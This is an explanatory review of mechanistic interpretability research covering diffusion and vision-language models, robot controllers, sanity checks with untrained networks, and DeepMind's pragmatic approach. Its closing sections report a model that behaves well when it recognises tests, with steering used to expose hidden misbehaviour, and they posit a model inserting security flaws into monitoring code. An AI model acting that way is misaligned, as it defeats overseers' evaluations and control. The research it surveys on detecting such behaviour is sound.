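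Mazur and colleagues found a related change in their attribution graphs for FLUX.1, where features depended more on the prompt in early steps and more on the developing image in later ones. Other researchers are building tools to follow such changes. *Residualized Temporal Sparse Autoencoders for Interpreting Diffusion Models* (2026) trains SAEs on how an activation develops over six points in a 50-step run. *Interpreting Diffusion Model Activations in Natural Language* (2026) uses a language model to answer questions about a picture, based on the generator's activations at step 6. *DreamReader* (2026) is a toolkit for intervening on any part of a generator, including its text encoder and decoder.

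### Sparse autoencoders on SDXL Turbo

Researchers can avoid some of these difficulties by studying a model that needs only one step. In *One-Step is Enough*, Surkov, Wendler and colleagues (2024) trained SAEs on SDXL Turbo, which generates a picture in one to four steps. They chose the four transformer blocks that most affect the picture and trained an SAE on what each block adds to its input. The best SAEs had 5,120 features, with 160 active at each image position.

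To test the features, the researchers generated two pictures from the same noise, such as one of a pig and one of a bunny. They outlined both animals, then removed some of the bunny's features from its run and added features from the pig's, which produced a mixture of the two animals. Across nine kinds of edit, they compared how well the new picture matched the desired caption with how much it differed from the original. SAE features gave a better trade-off than neurons or whole activations for every kind except deleting an object, where the edit sometimes moved the object instead. However, transferring whole activations also worked very well, so the main advantage of the features was finer control.

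Most of the features for changing objects and details came from one block, and most of those for colour, material, background and style came from another. A third, earlier block had strongly affected composition when the researchers changed its features by hand, but it supplied few features in this test, probably because the two pictures started from the same noise and similar prompts and so often had similar layouts. Like patching, the test can find only what differs between the two runs.

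The same SAEs also worked on the ordinary, multi-step version of SDXL. Most of the active features stayed the same from one step to the next. This is consistent with the Stable Diffusion 1.4 results, because a feature can stay active while its effect on the picture changes.

Using the SAEs on ordinary SDXL required a correction for guidance. At each step, the model predicts the noise twice, with the prompt and without it, and exaggerates the difference:

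final prediction = with prompt + α · (with prompt − without prompt)

Suppose adding a feature shifts either prediction by δ, and α is 4. If researchers add it to both runs, the shifts cancel in the brackets and the final prediction moves by only δ. If they add it to the run with the prompt and subtract it from the other, the final prediction moves by δ + 4 · 2δ = 9δ. Surkov and colleagues used the second approach.

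They also showed a few examples of steering FLUX, a model with 12 billion weights. *Interpreting Large Text-to-Image Diffusion Models with Dictionary Learning* (2025) reports further successes on FLUX after adapting the method to the way the model normalises its activations.

### A circuit for "above" and "to the left of"

The most detailed account of how a generator follows a prompt comes from small models built for the purpose. In *Circuit Mechanisms for Spatial Relation Generation in Diffusion Transformers*, Wang, Fan and Pan (2026) trained diffusion transformers on prompts such as "red square above and to the left of blue circle", covering eight spatial relations in all. In one version of the model, the text encoder gave each word a fixed random vector and marked its position in the prompt, so the generator itself had to derive the relation.

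It did so mainly with two cross-attention heads:

1. At the first step, before the latent contains any picture, a head in layer 2 compares each image position with the relation word. For "above", its attention is strongest at the top and fades towards the bottom. It then writes a tag at the positions where the first object should go.
2. A head in layer 4 reads the tag. Tagged positions attend to the word "square" and receive information about that shape.

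When the researchers blocked the first head from attending to the relation words, the share of pictures with the right arrangement fell from 67% to 33%. Blocking the second head's attention to the shape words lowered shape accuracy from 90% to 76%. The same changes to other heads had little effect. To test the connection between the two heads, the researchers gave the second head only position information and the first head's output. These inputs were enough for tagged positions to attend to "square", and the pattern largely disappeared without the tag.

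A second version used T5, which mixes information from the whole prompt into each word's vector. This generator hardly needed the relation word because it took the relation from the vector for the second shape. The researchers could move the object without changing its shape or colour by subtracting the "lower left" direction from that vector and adding the "lower right" direction.

This circuit also explains why adding "the" before the second object lowered the T5 version's accuracy on spatial relations from 81% to 50%. The added word alters the vector that holds the relation. With the same change, the version with random vectors went from 84% to 86%. As with the Clock and the Pizza, the two networks performed about equally well on their task but had learned different mechanisms, and the difference showed only on unusual inputs.

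It is less clear how much of this applies to full-sized generators. In PixArt-Sigma, the researchers found a few heads strongly associated with spatial relations, and they found information about the relation in both the relation word and the object words. But the model produced the right arrangement with any regularity for only 8 of 30 pairs of objects, so there was little successful behaviour to explain.

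### Do robot controllers use their instructions?

A vision-language-action model receives camera images and an instruction, such as to put a cup on a plate, and produces a short sequence of robot movements. Its developers usually start from a VLM. In *Do Vision-Language-Action Models Understand Instructions?*, Wulff and Cangelosi studied two such models, π0.5 and GR00T N1.7. Both pass the VLM's activations to a second network, the action expert, which generates movements in much the same way as a diffusion model generates pictures. During training, it receives a mixture of random noise x₀ and a demonstrated movement x₁,

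x_t = (1 − t) · x₀ + t · x₁

and has to predict the difference x₁ − x₀. The squared error of this prediction served as the measure for patching.

The researchers took 10,000 moments from recorded demonstrations of ten tasks and changed only the instruction, in five ways:

- replacing a word with a synonym;
- replacing it with a broader term, such as "fruit" for "apple";
- reversing a direction, such as "left" to "right";
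- naming an object that wasn't in the scene;
- deleting the instruction.

They then estimated how much each layer of the action expert contributed to the resulting change. Reversing a direction had the largest estimated effects, mostly in early layers. In GR00T, naming an absent object had almost the same effect as using a synonym, which suggests the model relied heavily on the scene to identify the object. Deleting the instruction had the strongest effect in GR00T's late layers.

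The results for π0.5 are much less certain because most of them are gradient estimates, which didn't match the results of real patching in this model. The correlation between the two methods was 0.09, compared with 0.95 for GR00T. When the researchers reversed directions in π0.5, the two methods gave effects with opposite signs.

For both models, the measure also cannot distinguish a robot that follows a changed instruction from one that is confused by it, because the researchers always compared the predicted movement with the original demonstration. If the instruction changes from the left plate to the right one, correctly reaching for the right plate counts as an error. The experiment therefore shows that the instruction affects the movement, but not that the model understands it. The researchers suggest letting the robot carry out the changed instructions to see whether it follows them.

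Earlier studies had mostly tried to change what robots do. Wulff and Cangelosi cite Häon and colleagues (2025), who steered robot-control models, and Miao and colleagues (2026), who steered them using differences between successful and failed attempts. Miao and colleagues concluded that the models contain useful knowledge about their tasks that they don't normally use. Grant and colleagues (2026) studied five models and found that, after fine-tuning, they relied almost entirely on vision. When the instruction was empty, inserting visual activations from another run recovered nearly the same behaviour.

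This is consistent with the effects of changed instructions, because a robot may be able to complete a familiar task from the scene alone yet still move differently when the wording changes. The ten tasks don't show how much instructions matter in general, because their scenes are simple and often give clues to what the robot should do.

### Sound, video and other gaps

Objects in a picture mostly occupy separate regions, but two people speaking at once overlap in the same stretch of a recording, so patching the activations for that stretch can affect both voices. However, sound waves add together, so researchers can make well-matched pairs of recordings by mixing the same background with two different voices. *Inside the Latent Flow* (2026) takes a causal approach to attention in models that separate a recording into its sources, and cites the work on cross-attention maps in Stable Diffusion.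 Separating sounds is a different task from recognising or producing speech, so the results may not carry over to speech models.

At LLaVA's 576 tokens per image, 16 frames of video would take 9,216 image tokens. Some information, such as which of two events came first, isn't in any single frame, so adding noise or making a swap in only one frame can't isolate it. Wulff and Cangelosi cite a 2026 study by Shi and colleagues that extends causal tracing to video models, but this work is newer than the tracing of language and image models.

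Lin and colleagues left single transformers that both interpret and generate images out of their survey for lack of studies, but suggested the logit lens as a starting point for studying them. In November 2026, *Understanding AI from the Inside* still listed transferring existing methods to non-transformer networks as an open problem.

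## Why multimodal models have been studied less

Mechanistic interpretability began with image classifiers. *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (2025) reports that the vast majority of research had covered convolutional image models and BERT-style and GPT-style text models. It doesn't list models that combine images with text, although it predicts that the most advanced future models will be multimodal by default.

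### The size of the gap

In February 2025, Lin and colleagues reviewed each method and found something missing for almost all of them. The table compares their findings with later work.

| Method | Early 2025, according to Lin and colleagues | Late 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Activation patching | Relatively limited use | Matched pairs of images in several VLMs, and first studies of sound and video |
| Circuits for a task | An open problem | Circuits in several VLMs, and attribution graphs for Gemma 3 and FLUX.1 |
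| Steering | Mostly required further training | Steering with SAE features in CLIP, LLaVA and image generators |
| Software | Few tools, many of them for viewing attention | Toolkits for image encoders, image generators and transcoders |

They also knew of no benchmark for comparing interpretability methods on multimodal models, whereas language models had several.

Paper counts are less informative. *Decoding the Multimodal Maze* (2025), a systematic review, finds that language is the most common type of data in work on explaining multimodal models, followed by vision. But the review covers all kinds of explanation and leaves out text-only models, so it can't be used to measure how far multimodal work lags behind work on language models.

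Anthropic's published interpretability research is almost entirely about text, although according to the company's index of that research, it builds heavily on the Circuits thread, which was about an image classifier. The index has 47 entries from December 2021 to November 2025. Only one description, for a set of short updates, mentions visual features, and that study used pictures made of text. The descriptions slightly undercount the work on images, since the paper on Claude 3 Sonnet's features also tested those features on photographs.

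How much of the gap remains depends on the kind of model. Researchers have now tried all the main methods on VLMs, but *Do Audio-Visual Large Language Models Really See and Hear?* (2026) still calls the field "nascent" for multimodal language models, and *From Senses to Decisions* (2026) describes its extension beyond text as recent. For speech and other audio, *Causal Tracing of Audio-Text Fusion in Large Audio Language Models* (2026) finds that most researchers still only observe activations and don't intervene on them. *Do Vision-Language-Action Models Understand Instructions?* (October 2026) reports no known earlier systematic study of how a change of wording affects a robot controller's internal computation.

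### Corrupting images and sound

In *Foundations in Multimodal Mechanistic Interpretability*, a talk at MIT, Rudman attributes the gap to one cause, the lack of effective ways to corrupt images for causal experiments. He helped develop NOTICE, the method of patching between matched pairs of images, so he has a stake in this explanation. It has some support, because noise and matched pairs gave different results in BLIP. But it applies only to patching, and Lin and colleagues also found gaps in research using probes, lenses and sparse autoencoders, which need no corrupted input.

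Researchers also found several solutions within a few years. Rudman's own dataset, VisualCounterfact, contains images of common objects with altered colour, size or texture, such as a purple banana. He reports using it to find a mechanism that controls whether a model answers from the image or from what it learned in training.

He also found that the vision encoders he tested represent geometrically different shapes in nearly the same way, and that the VLMs almost always failed to count a shape's sides. If an encoder gives a heptagon and an octagon almost the same vectors, a matched pair of these shapes is of little use because patching has hardly any difference to transfer. Better image editing won't solve this problem. Text is easier in this respect because two different words enter a language model as different vectors.

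A similar problem arises with sound. The study of audio-text fusion replaced each recording with silence, then restored activations from the original run by layer or by token. This method is simple, but it removes the words, the speaker's voice and the background all at once, so it can show where sound matters to the answer but not which property of the sound is responsible.

### Tokens without words and encoders without common units

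*Prisma* (Joseph, Suresh and colleagues, 2025), a paper about a software toolkit, explains why methods for text don't apply directly to image encoders. Image patches have no fixed vocabulary. Most encoders also aren't trained to predict a next token, so researchers have to interpret the output in other ways, such as comparing it with other vectors or feeding it to an image generator.

This was an obstacle for the logit lens, but *LatentLens* and other newer lenses have since made image tokens readable inside language models, so much of the difficulty came from the logit lens itself. The difficulty remains for encoders such as DINO, which learn from images alone and so have no shared space for comparing images with captions.

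Separate encoders add another difficulty, because a neuron or head in one has no obvious equivalent in another. Agarwal points out that a multimodal model may combine a convolutional network for images, a graph network for graphs and a transformer for text. VLMs also differ from one another more than language models do. According to *Mechanistic Interpretability Meets Vision Language Models*, a review of the field, they vary in their encoders, connectors and training data, and in whether developers keep the encoder frozen. A result from one model may therefore not apply to another, as happened with the finding about which layers LLaVA appeared to use to recall facts.

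Interpretability tools made for a language model may not work even on a multimodal model built from it. Friedman, Gupta and colleagues compared Google's text model Gemma 2 with PaliGemma 2, a VLM built from it. Their abstract, in the INTERPLAY Workshop's *Accepted Papers*, reports that SAEs trained on the text model work poorly on the multimodal one. Features learned from text in Claude 3 Sonnet did respond to photographs, but they were trained and tested on the same model, which already handled both text and images.

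These differences make research on VLMs slower and less cumulative. The research is still possible because everything after the projector in a typical VLM happens in one transformer, with the same kinds of attention heads and neurons throughout.

### The cost of images

Images also produce many activations to explain. SAEs trained on CLIP can use 500 or more features for a single patch, many times more than SAEs for GPT-2 use per token. In another researcher's SAE for a different image encoder, the token that summarises the whole image activated 122,631 features.

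Joseph and colleagues suggest that part of the difference comes from patch size. Their CLIP encoder divides an image into about 50 patches, while GPT-2 can process up to 1,024 tokens, about 20 times as many. Dividing 500 by 20 gives 25 features, which is similar to the number for GPT-2. But this comparison is valid only if one picture contains about as much information as 1,024 tokens of text, and they give no evidence for that. They also suggest that SAE training methods developed for text may be poorly suited to images.

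One small picture split into 50 patches, with 500 features each, gives 25,000 feature activations. Labelling is slow even after pruning. In *Circuit Tracing in Vision-Language Models*, Yang and colleagues needed 20 hours of computing to collect examples for the features in one graph. Video multiplies the number of tokens further, and the Prisma paper names computing costs as one reason for the lack of work on video.

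Cost helps explain why most interpretability studies of VLMs use models with only 2 to 7 billion weights. But it can't explain why researchers paid so little attention to image encoders, since the smaller CLIP encoders have fewer weights than GPT-2 small, one of the most studied language models.

### Software

Researchers who study language models can use TransformerLens, a library for recording and changing activations, and can download SAEs that others have already trained. Joseph and colleagues argue that vision research fell behind partly because it lacked both. Prisma, which they describe in a paper from April 2025, provides them for vision:

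- access to the activations and weights of more than 75 image and video transformers, with names that match those in TransformerLens;
- more than 80 trained SAEs, covering every layer of a CLIP encoder and a DINO encoder;
- support for training transcoders and for automated circuit search with ACDC;
- toy image transformers with one to four layers, for researchers with little computing power.

It covers encoders rather than complete VLMs, so someone studying LLaVA still needs other software for the language model.

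The lack of tools for multimodal models may be a result of low interest as well as a cause of it, though better tools would surely help newcomers. Anthropic's researchers also lacked suitable software when they turned to transformers in 2021, but they had decided to study language models and built what they needed. The first entries in their index include Garcon, their system for studying large models, and PySvelte, a program for interactive diagrams.

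### Two research communities and a focus on safety

Computer-vision researchers had long studied the insides of networks with their own methods. Lin and colleagues describe Network Dissection, a 2017 method that compares a neuron's activations with labelled regions of images. If the neuron responds mainly to regions labelled "tree", the method labels it a tree neuron. Later versions write a description instead of choosing a label from a list. Surveys don't always count such work as mechanistic interpretability, which explains part of the gap. The rest comes from a difference in method, since vision researchers mostly used feature visualisation and attention maps while language researchers were tracing circuits.

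Sonia Joseph, Prisma's lead author, has worked in both communities. She spent the summer of 2024 studying SAEs on vision models in MATS, a training programme for AI safety researchers, and then joined Meta's AI laboratory, FAIR, as a visiting researcher. By her account, SAE research had largely developed on two internet forums concerned with AI safety. FAIR was known for its work on images and video, expertise the safety researchers lacked. It had its own interpretability research, but most people there were unfamiliar with the mechanistic kind. She also thought that safety researchers were wrong to treat multimodal interpretability as a simple extension of the work on language.

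Interpretability and computer-vision researchers had few occasions to meet. The researchers who proposed a workshop on mechanistic interpretability for CVPR 2025, a leading computer-vision conference, knew of no earlier vision workshop on the subject. Their proposal on Manifund, *the first workshop on mechanistic interpretability for vision*, adds that workshops at general machine-learning conferences were popular but mostly about language models. A mechanistic interpretability workshop at one such conference, NeurIPS 2025, attracted more than 600 people, according to Lee and Arcuschin Moreno in *Workshop on Mechanistic Interpretability*.

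The organisers of the vision workshop attribute the difference in size to safety. They argue that language processing has traditionally had closer links with safety research, and that companies commonly address safety when developing large language models. This is an opinion, but it fits the history better than the technical explanations. By 2020, Olah's group had found features and circuits in an image classifier, and it was making progress when several members left for Anthropic and turned to language. No technical obstacle forced them to stop, though obstacles such as unreadable image tokens explain why the return to images was slow.

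The safety argument for studying only text has also weakened. If the most advanced models accept images, researchers who study only their text processing miss one way a model can go wrong. Lin and colleagues cite a 2025 study by Xu and colleagues, which located the internal states that a VLM's safety mechanisms depend on and found that they didn't match between images and text. Safety training on text may therefore not protect a model against a harmful request in a picture.

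### Do the methods carry over?

Lin and colleagues conclude that methods for language models extend to multimodal ones with moderate adjustments, particularly when a model treats its visual and textual inputs similarly. Agarwal argued the opposite in June 2025, claiming that fusion layers mix the modalities so thoroughly that changing one activation can have unpredictable effects on the rest. He also claims that influence between modalities travels along "distributed, non-modular pathways", and that multimodal models therefore have no analogue of circuits that researchers could isolate and patch. *Multimodal Function Vectors for Visual Relations* (2025) also names the fusion of visual and textual inputs as the main difficulty, but points to several cases of progress.

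The claim about circuits was wrong, at least for VLMs. In the same month, Nikankin and colleagues published circuits for five tasks in three VLMs, using a gradient method developed for text. Gandikota and colleagues later separated three groups of heads in Qwen3-VL-8B, showed that each had a distinct function, and redirected the model's answer by patching them. These groups are as modular as most circuits in language models. The patches also had the predicted effects, which counts against the claim that fused layers can't be studied with causal experiments.

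These results all concern the part of the model after the vision encoder. When other researchers patched every head in the encoders of several VLMs, no single head had much effect, although the encoder's whole output did. Agarwal's description may be accurate for vision encoders. His own experiment used a graph-language model, and circuits in VLMs are not evidence about that kind of model.

Some of his other evidence is weaker. He takes Neo and colleagues' experiment on LLaVA as a sign that gradient methods fail on multimodal models, but the tokens the gradient method chose still mattered far more than random ones. Gradient estimates can be wrong in language models too.

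Lin and colleagues' conclusion has held up better, but "moderate adjustments" can be misleading. An unadjusted method usually still produces a result, but that result may be wrong, as seems to have happened with noise in BLIP and with the logit lens on image tokens. *Do Vision-Language-Action Models Understand Instructions?* cites another example from Grant and colleagues, who found that averaging a robot controller's activations over token positions destroyed information the robot needed to act, even though the averages could be reconstructed well. Similar averages had yielded useful features in a text model. Lin and colleagues themselves say that real insight often requires carefully tailored adaptations. The code changes may be small, but researchers need a causal test to know which ones to make.

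### Measuring how modalities interact

Agarwal's more lasting objection is that explaining each input separately doesn't show how the model combines them. Suppose a model diagnoses pneumonia from a chest X-ray and a doctor's note. One method highlights the lungs in the X-ray, and another highlights "cough" in the note. Together they suggest that the model used both, but it may have ignored the X-ray. The circuits that Nikankin and colleagues found don't address this, because the researchers compared a picture with an equivalent text and didn't study how a model combines the two when both are relevant to the answer.

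Agarwal proposes three standards for explanations of multimodal models. He calls the first Granger modality influence, after a statistical test of whether one series of data helps to predict another. For a modality m, such as the image, researchers replace the input with a neutral one, such as a blank picture. They then measure the change in the model's output f and in the explanation E:

Δf = |f(x) − f(x without m)|

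ΔE = ‖E(x) − E(x without m)‖

The standard requires constants α > 0 and β ≥ 0 such that, for every input,

ΔE ≥ α · Δf − β

If the output depends heavily on the image, the explanation must therefore change when the image is removed. The formula doesn't catch explanations that exaggerate a modality's role, though Agarwal says it does. If the model ignores the X-ray, Δf is 0 and the right-hand side is at most 0, so any explanation passes, including the misleading map of the lungs in his own example. The standard would also need an upper limit on ΔE.

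The second standard, synergistic faithfulness, tests the parts of each modality that an explanation marks as important. Keeping only those parts should leave the output almost unchanged, and removing only them should change it substantially. These two tests resemble restoring and corrupting activations in patching.

The third, unified stability, requires that small changes that don't affect the output hardly affect the explanation, even when the change is in another modality. In Agarwal's example, a model gives a photograph of a dog the same caption before and after a tiny alteration, but the concept-based explanation changes considerably, with "memes" now ranking above "puppy".

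Agarwal leaves the constants in all three standards open, so researchers would have to choose limits before an explanation could clearly fail. There is also a deeper problem, which is that changing one modality at a time doesn't measure an interaction. Statisticians usually compare all four combinations:

interaction = f(both) − f(image only) − f(text only) + f(neither)

Three invented models show the difference:

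| How the model combines its inputs | Both | Image only | Text only | Neither | Δf for each modality | Interaction |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adds their evidence | 2 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Needs both | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Needs either one | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | −1 |

Δf is the same for the first two models, although only the second depends on a combination of image and text. For the third model, Δf is zero for both modalities, as if the model used neither. The third model could also fail the second standard even with a correct explanation, because removing the evidence from the X-ray changes nothing when the note supplies the same information.

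Researchers were already working on related measures. *Quantifying Modality Contributions via Disentangling Multimodal Representations* (2025) cites several, including MM-SHAP, which measures how much each modality contributes regardless of whether the model's answer is right. *RL Teaches VLMs Where to Attend but Not How to Perceive* (2026) describes a newer measure by Liu and colleagues, the relative attention each type of token receives. They found that a VLM can register the relevant visual evidence and still not make full use of it, a failure they call "seeing but not believing". Agarwal's warning about attention applies to this measure too, because a model may attend strongly to part of an image that has no effect on its answer.

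Studies of audio-visual models combine two methods from research on text models. *Do Audio-Visual Large Language Models Really See and Hear?* uses the logit lens to check whether information about a sound is present, then blocks attention between chosen tokens to trace where that information goes. *From Senses to Decisions* also traces how information from sound and images reaches the answer. This approach can distinguish missing information from information that the model has but fails to use. The results still need careful interpretation when the sound and picture agree, because blocking one may have no effect if the model can get the same information from the other.

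Agarwal suggests testing explanations on artificial tasks in which researchers know how much each modality contributes. The three models in the table would be a simple start, since a method that can't distinguish them on an artificial task is unlikely to do so with a real X-ray and note.

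## How explanations are tested, and whether full reverse engineering is still the goal

Researchers can catch a wrong explanation on an artificial task because they know the right one. They can also run a method on a network that has learned nothing, where any mechanism they find must be an illusion.

### Explanations of untrained networks

In 2009, researchers put a dead salmon in an MRI scanner, showed it photographs of people in social situations, and asked it to judge their emotions. The standard analysis of the time still found spots in its brain whose activity predicted the emotional scenes. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) argues that interpretability research has a similar problem. In its example, researchers gave the language model BERT random weights and recorded its activations on 300 sentences from film reviews. Some directions in these activations correlated with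 whether the review was positive, and a probe could predict this more accurately than guessing.

The correlations could easily be due to chance. At the usual significance threshold, p < 0.05, about one in twenty meaningless comparisons will appear significant. Testing 20 directions in each of 13 layers takes 260 comparisons, so a researcher should expect about 13 false positives. The standard correction divides the threshold by the number of comparisons, and the researchers don't expect their correlations to remain significant after it.

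Probes are a harder case because random weights scramble a sentence without erasing it. A review containing "terrible" still produces different activations from one containing "wonderful", and a probe can learn this difference from its labels even though the untrained network has learned nothing about sentiment. The fair baseline is therefore a probe on an untrained copy of the network. Suppose guessing gives 50% accuracy, a probe on the untrained copy 70%, and a probe on the trained network 75%. Training then accounts for only 5 of the 25 points above guessing. When the researchers made this comparison, some findings disappeared and the remaining effects shrank substantially.

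Other methods have the same weakness. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* cites Heap and colleagues (2025), who found seemingly interpretable SAE features in transformers with random weights. One likely reason is that the text itself has structure. A phrase like "Golden Gate Bridge" is rare, so it can produce a distinctive activation pattern in any network that processes it. A readable label is therefore weak evidence that a model learned a concept. The bridge feature in Claude 3 Sonnet has better support because strengthening it changed what Claude wrote about itself.

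Interventions can also mislead. In causal abstraction, researchers propose an algorithm, match its variables to parts of a network, and check whether swapping those parts changes the output as the algorithm predicts. Sutter and colleagues (2025) showed that this test can succeed on random networks when the rule for matching variables to activations can be arbitrarily complicated, because the rule can then do the computing itself.

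Besides comparing a model with a fully random copy, researchers can randomise one block, rotate a representation, or use a checkpoint from early in training. For example, if a probe works as well after they randomise a block as it did before, that block probably didn't supply the information.

### Several circuits for one behaviour

Several explanations of a trained network can pass the same tests. Méloux and colleagues (2025) studied networks small enough that they could check every candidate explanation. They found that several circuits could reproduce the same behaviour, and that one circuit could have several interpretations.

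An invented network shows how this happens. It receives two inputs, x₁ and x₂, each 0 or 1, and has to answer "yes" when they differ. It has four neurons:

h₁ = ReLU(x₁ − x₂)
h₂ = ReLU(x₂ − x₁)
h₃ = ReLU(x₁ + x₂)
h₄ = ReLU(x₁ + x₂ − 1)

y = ½(h₁ + h₂) + ½(h₃ − 2h₄)

The answer is "yes" if y is above 0.25.

| x₁, x₂ | h₁ | h₂ | h₃ | h₄ | y, all neurons | y, only h₁ and h₂ | y, only h₃ and h₄ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
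| 0, 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 1, 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| 0, 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| 1, 1 | 0 | 0 | 2 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Two circuits in the network have no neurons in common, yet each is enough to get every answer right. A researcher who keeps only h₁ and h₂ might conclude that the network checks whether one input is larger than the other, while a researcher who keeps only h₃ and h₄ might conclude that it counts the ones and cancels the total when there are two.

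*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* calls this overdetermination, where several mechanisms are each enough to produce the behaviour. It mainly affects causal methods, and the remedy is to ask more detailed questions. Here, measuring y instead of the yes-or-no answer would work, because removing either pair of neurons halves y. Probes and SAEs have a different problem, underspecification, where many explanations fit the recorded data equally well. Researchers then have to restrict what counts as an explanation, for example by preferring simpler ones.

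The paper proposes that researchers treat an explanation as a simplified model of the network rather than its one true algorithm, and state in advance which questions it should answer, what form it may take and how they will measure its errors. For the indirect-object circuit, they might ask what GPT-2 small outputs after various ablations, limit the explanation to a subset of its attention heads, and measure error as a gap in logit difference. This would make claims easier to compare, but it doesn't imply that networks have no definite mechanism. In the invented network, the full formula is a correct and complete account, and the ambiguity appeared only because each researcher looked for a smaller one.

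### Benchmarks with known answers

Researchers can also build a network whose mechanism they know, then see whether a method recovers it. Tracr, a compiler that Google DeepMind researchers released in 2023, turns a short program into the weights of a transformer. But compiled weights are much tidier than trained ones, so a method may pass this test and still fail on a trained model. Researchers can test SAEs in a similar way, using artificial data built from known features. When Korznikov and colleagues did this, their SAEs recovered under a tenth of the features.

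No one knows the correct explanation of how an ordinary language model works, so the Mechanistic Interpretability Benchmark (2025) compares methods by how well their results hold up under interventions. One of its two parts tests whether methods can locate a variable that the model is thought to use. In that part, a method that learns the location from examples did best, and SAE features did no better than neurons.

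Some benchmarks instead test whether an investigator can find a fault hidden in a model. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues used a deliberately misaligned model, and AI agents with natural language autoencoders did better than the comparison agents. This is closer to how safety researchers would use a tool. Success shows that the tool helped, but some of what it reported could still be false.

The forum user testingthewaters proposes that an explanation should, at minimum, help someone predict a model's behaviour better than reading the prompt alone would. Many feature labels might fail this test on ordinary text. If a feature labelled "Golden Gate Bridge" fires on a sentence about the bridge, someone who has read the sentence learns nothing new from the label.

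### Which checks researchers have run on multimodal models

The best-known test with randomised weights, by Adebayo and colleagues, evaluated saliency maps for image classifiers. In vision-language models (VLMs), which combine images with text, researchers more often compare the components they chose with random components of the same trained model. Gandikota and colleagues did this for their binding and gaze heads, and Schwettmann and colleagues did it for the neurons that turn image input into words.

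Such a control shows that the chosen components matter more than others, but not that a label reflects something the model learned. Photographs have regularities of their own, so an SAE might find features for stripes or blue skies even in an untrained vision encoder. VLMs are well suited to the stricter test because developers usually train the vision encoder, the projector and the language model separately. Researchers could randomise one of these and leave the others intact to see which part a finding depends on.

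There is already indirect evidence that circuits in VLMs aren't unique, and that more than one set of components can be sufficient for the same task. Nikankin and colleagues found that their text and image circuits consisted mostly of different components, yet the two circuits could exchange the parts that process the question or produce the answer with little harm.

Known-answer tests are the largest gap in multimodal work, given the lack of benchmarks that Lin and colleagues noted in early 2025. Wang, Fan and Pan came close by training small diffusion transformers on spatial relations, a task they controlled completely. But they still had to discover the mechanism the models learned, so they had no known answer to check their explanation against.

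### The obstacles Olah listed

Even a well-tested explanation usually covers one behaviour. *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability*, a 2025 paper by more than two dozen researchers from companies, universities and non-profit groups, sets out three steps needed for a fuller account: splitting the network into parts, describing what each part does, and testing those descriptions. It argues that even the first step is unsolved, because the parts that engineers designed, such as neurons, heads and layers, don't match the natural units of the computation. It also concludes that the field must solve many problems before most of the hoped-for benefits arrive.

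In July 2024, Olah gave a more specific list of four obstacles to a mechanistic understanding and a fifth task, "zooming out", that would remain afterwards.

| Obstacle | What it means | State in late 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Missing features | Dictionaries lack many features that the model uses | Still large: attribution graphs need error nodes for what transcoders miss |
| Cross-layer superposition | Neurons in several layers compute one feature together | Reduced by cross-layer transcoders |
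| Attention superposition | Several heads carry out one attention pattern together | Partly reduced by splitting attention scores into pairs of features |
| Interference weights | Overlapping features have accidental connections that look like real ones | Avoided for single prompts, not solved for whole models |
| Zooming out | Turning thousands of small facts into an account of the whole | Little progress: researchers still group features by hand |

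The toy model of superposition shows how interference weights arise. Its directions A = (1, 0) and B = (−0.5, 0.87) have a dot product of −0.5, so a detector for B registers −0.5 whenever A is present, even if the two features are unrelated. Someone reading the weights would see an inhibitory connection from A to B. Attribution graphs reduce this problem because each edge is a virtual weight multiplied by an activation, so the many features that are inactive on a prompt contribute nothing. However, each graph holds only for the prompt it was built on.

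If Cammarata is right that neurons are readable and networks don't combine unrelated things, then missing features and interference are largely problems with the dictionaries, and researchers can avoid them by studying the network directly. Zooming out would still be a problem, and it might even become harder, since a single token needs tens or hundreds of thousands of neurons, as inneratom-ai measured.

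### Google DeepMind's case for measurable usefulness

Neel Nanda, Arthur Conmy and Bilal Chughtai, who helped write the 2025 survey, also signed *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* in December 2025. In it, Google DeepMind's interpretability team announced that it had stopped pursuing near-complete reverse engineering. The team would instead work on problems that matter directly for the safe development of artificial general intelligence (AGI), and judge its methods by whether they helped.

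The team's leading example came from Anthropic. When Anthropic tested Claude Sonnet 4.5 for misaligned behaviour, the rate had dropped to 0%. The model had become better at recognising tests and behaved well when it noticed one. Nanda, in *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability*, a talk, describes how Anthropic's researchers responded. They recorded activations on a prompt indicating a test and on one indicating a real user, and subtracted the difference while the model ran:

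v = h(test) − h(real user)

h_new = h − α · v

where α sets the strength. With its awareness of the test partly suppressed, Sonnet 4.5 misbehaved about 8% of the time. Nanda draws two lessons from this. The experiment became possible only when models were capable enough to recognise tests. And it needed no circuits or dictionaries, only a subtraction.

The example is a good argument for simple methods, but it also shows why explanations still need to be checked. Pushing a model's activations in some direction may make it behave worse for reasons unrelated to tests. To conclude that 8% is closer to the true rate, researchers need to show that other vectors of the same size don't have the same effect.

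The team's second reason was its own work on SAEs. For much of 2024, it measured how accurately SAEs reconstructed activations for a given number of active features. According to *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*, the team learned little in the first six months about whether SAEs could make any activation interpretable. A lower error was better, but no one knew how low was enough. The team learned much more once it tried using SAEs for specific tasks, including the harmful-prompt classifiers that performed worse than a linear probe. In his talk, Nanda says SAEs proved better for discovery than for detecting or changing a known concept.

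The team derived a procedure from this. Researchers start from a distant goal, such as making future models unable to tell a test from real use, and choose a "proxy task" that they can measure on today's models. A proxy task is good if success on it would convince them that they were closer to the goal. They try the simplest methods first, including prompting the model or reading its written reasoning, and develop new ones only if those fail. The team still allows open-ended exploration, but with a time limit. Nanda's group aims for two weeks, then looks for an objective task to confirm that it found something true and useful.

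A third argument is that most existing techniques "struggle on today's important behaviours", as the team wrote in a passage quoted in *Unread, Not Unreadable* (Henry, 2026). These behaviours involve large models, complicated environments and long chains of reasoning, whereas a typical circuit explains one word. Nanda gives the example of a model that inserts a serious security flaw into monitoring code. Developers would need to know whether the model was confused or acting deliberately, and he thinks interpretability researchers can answer this without reverse-engineering the model.

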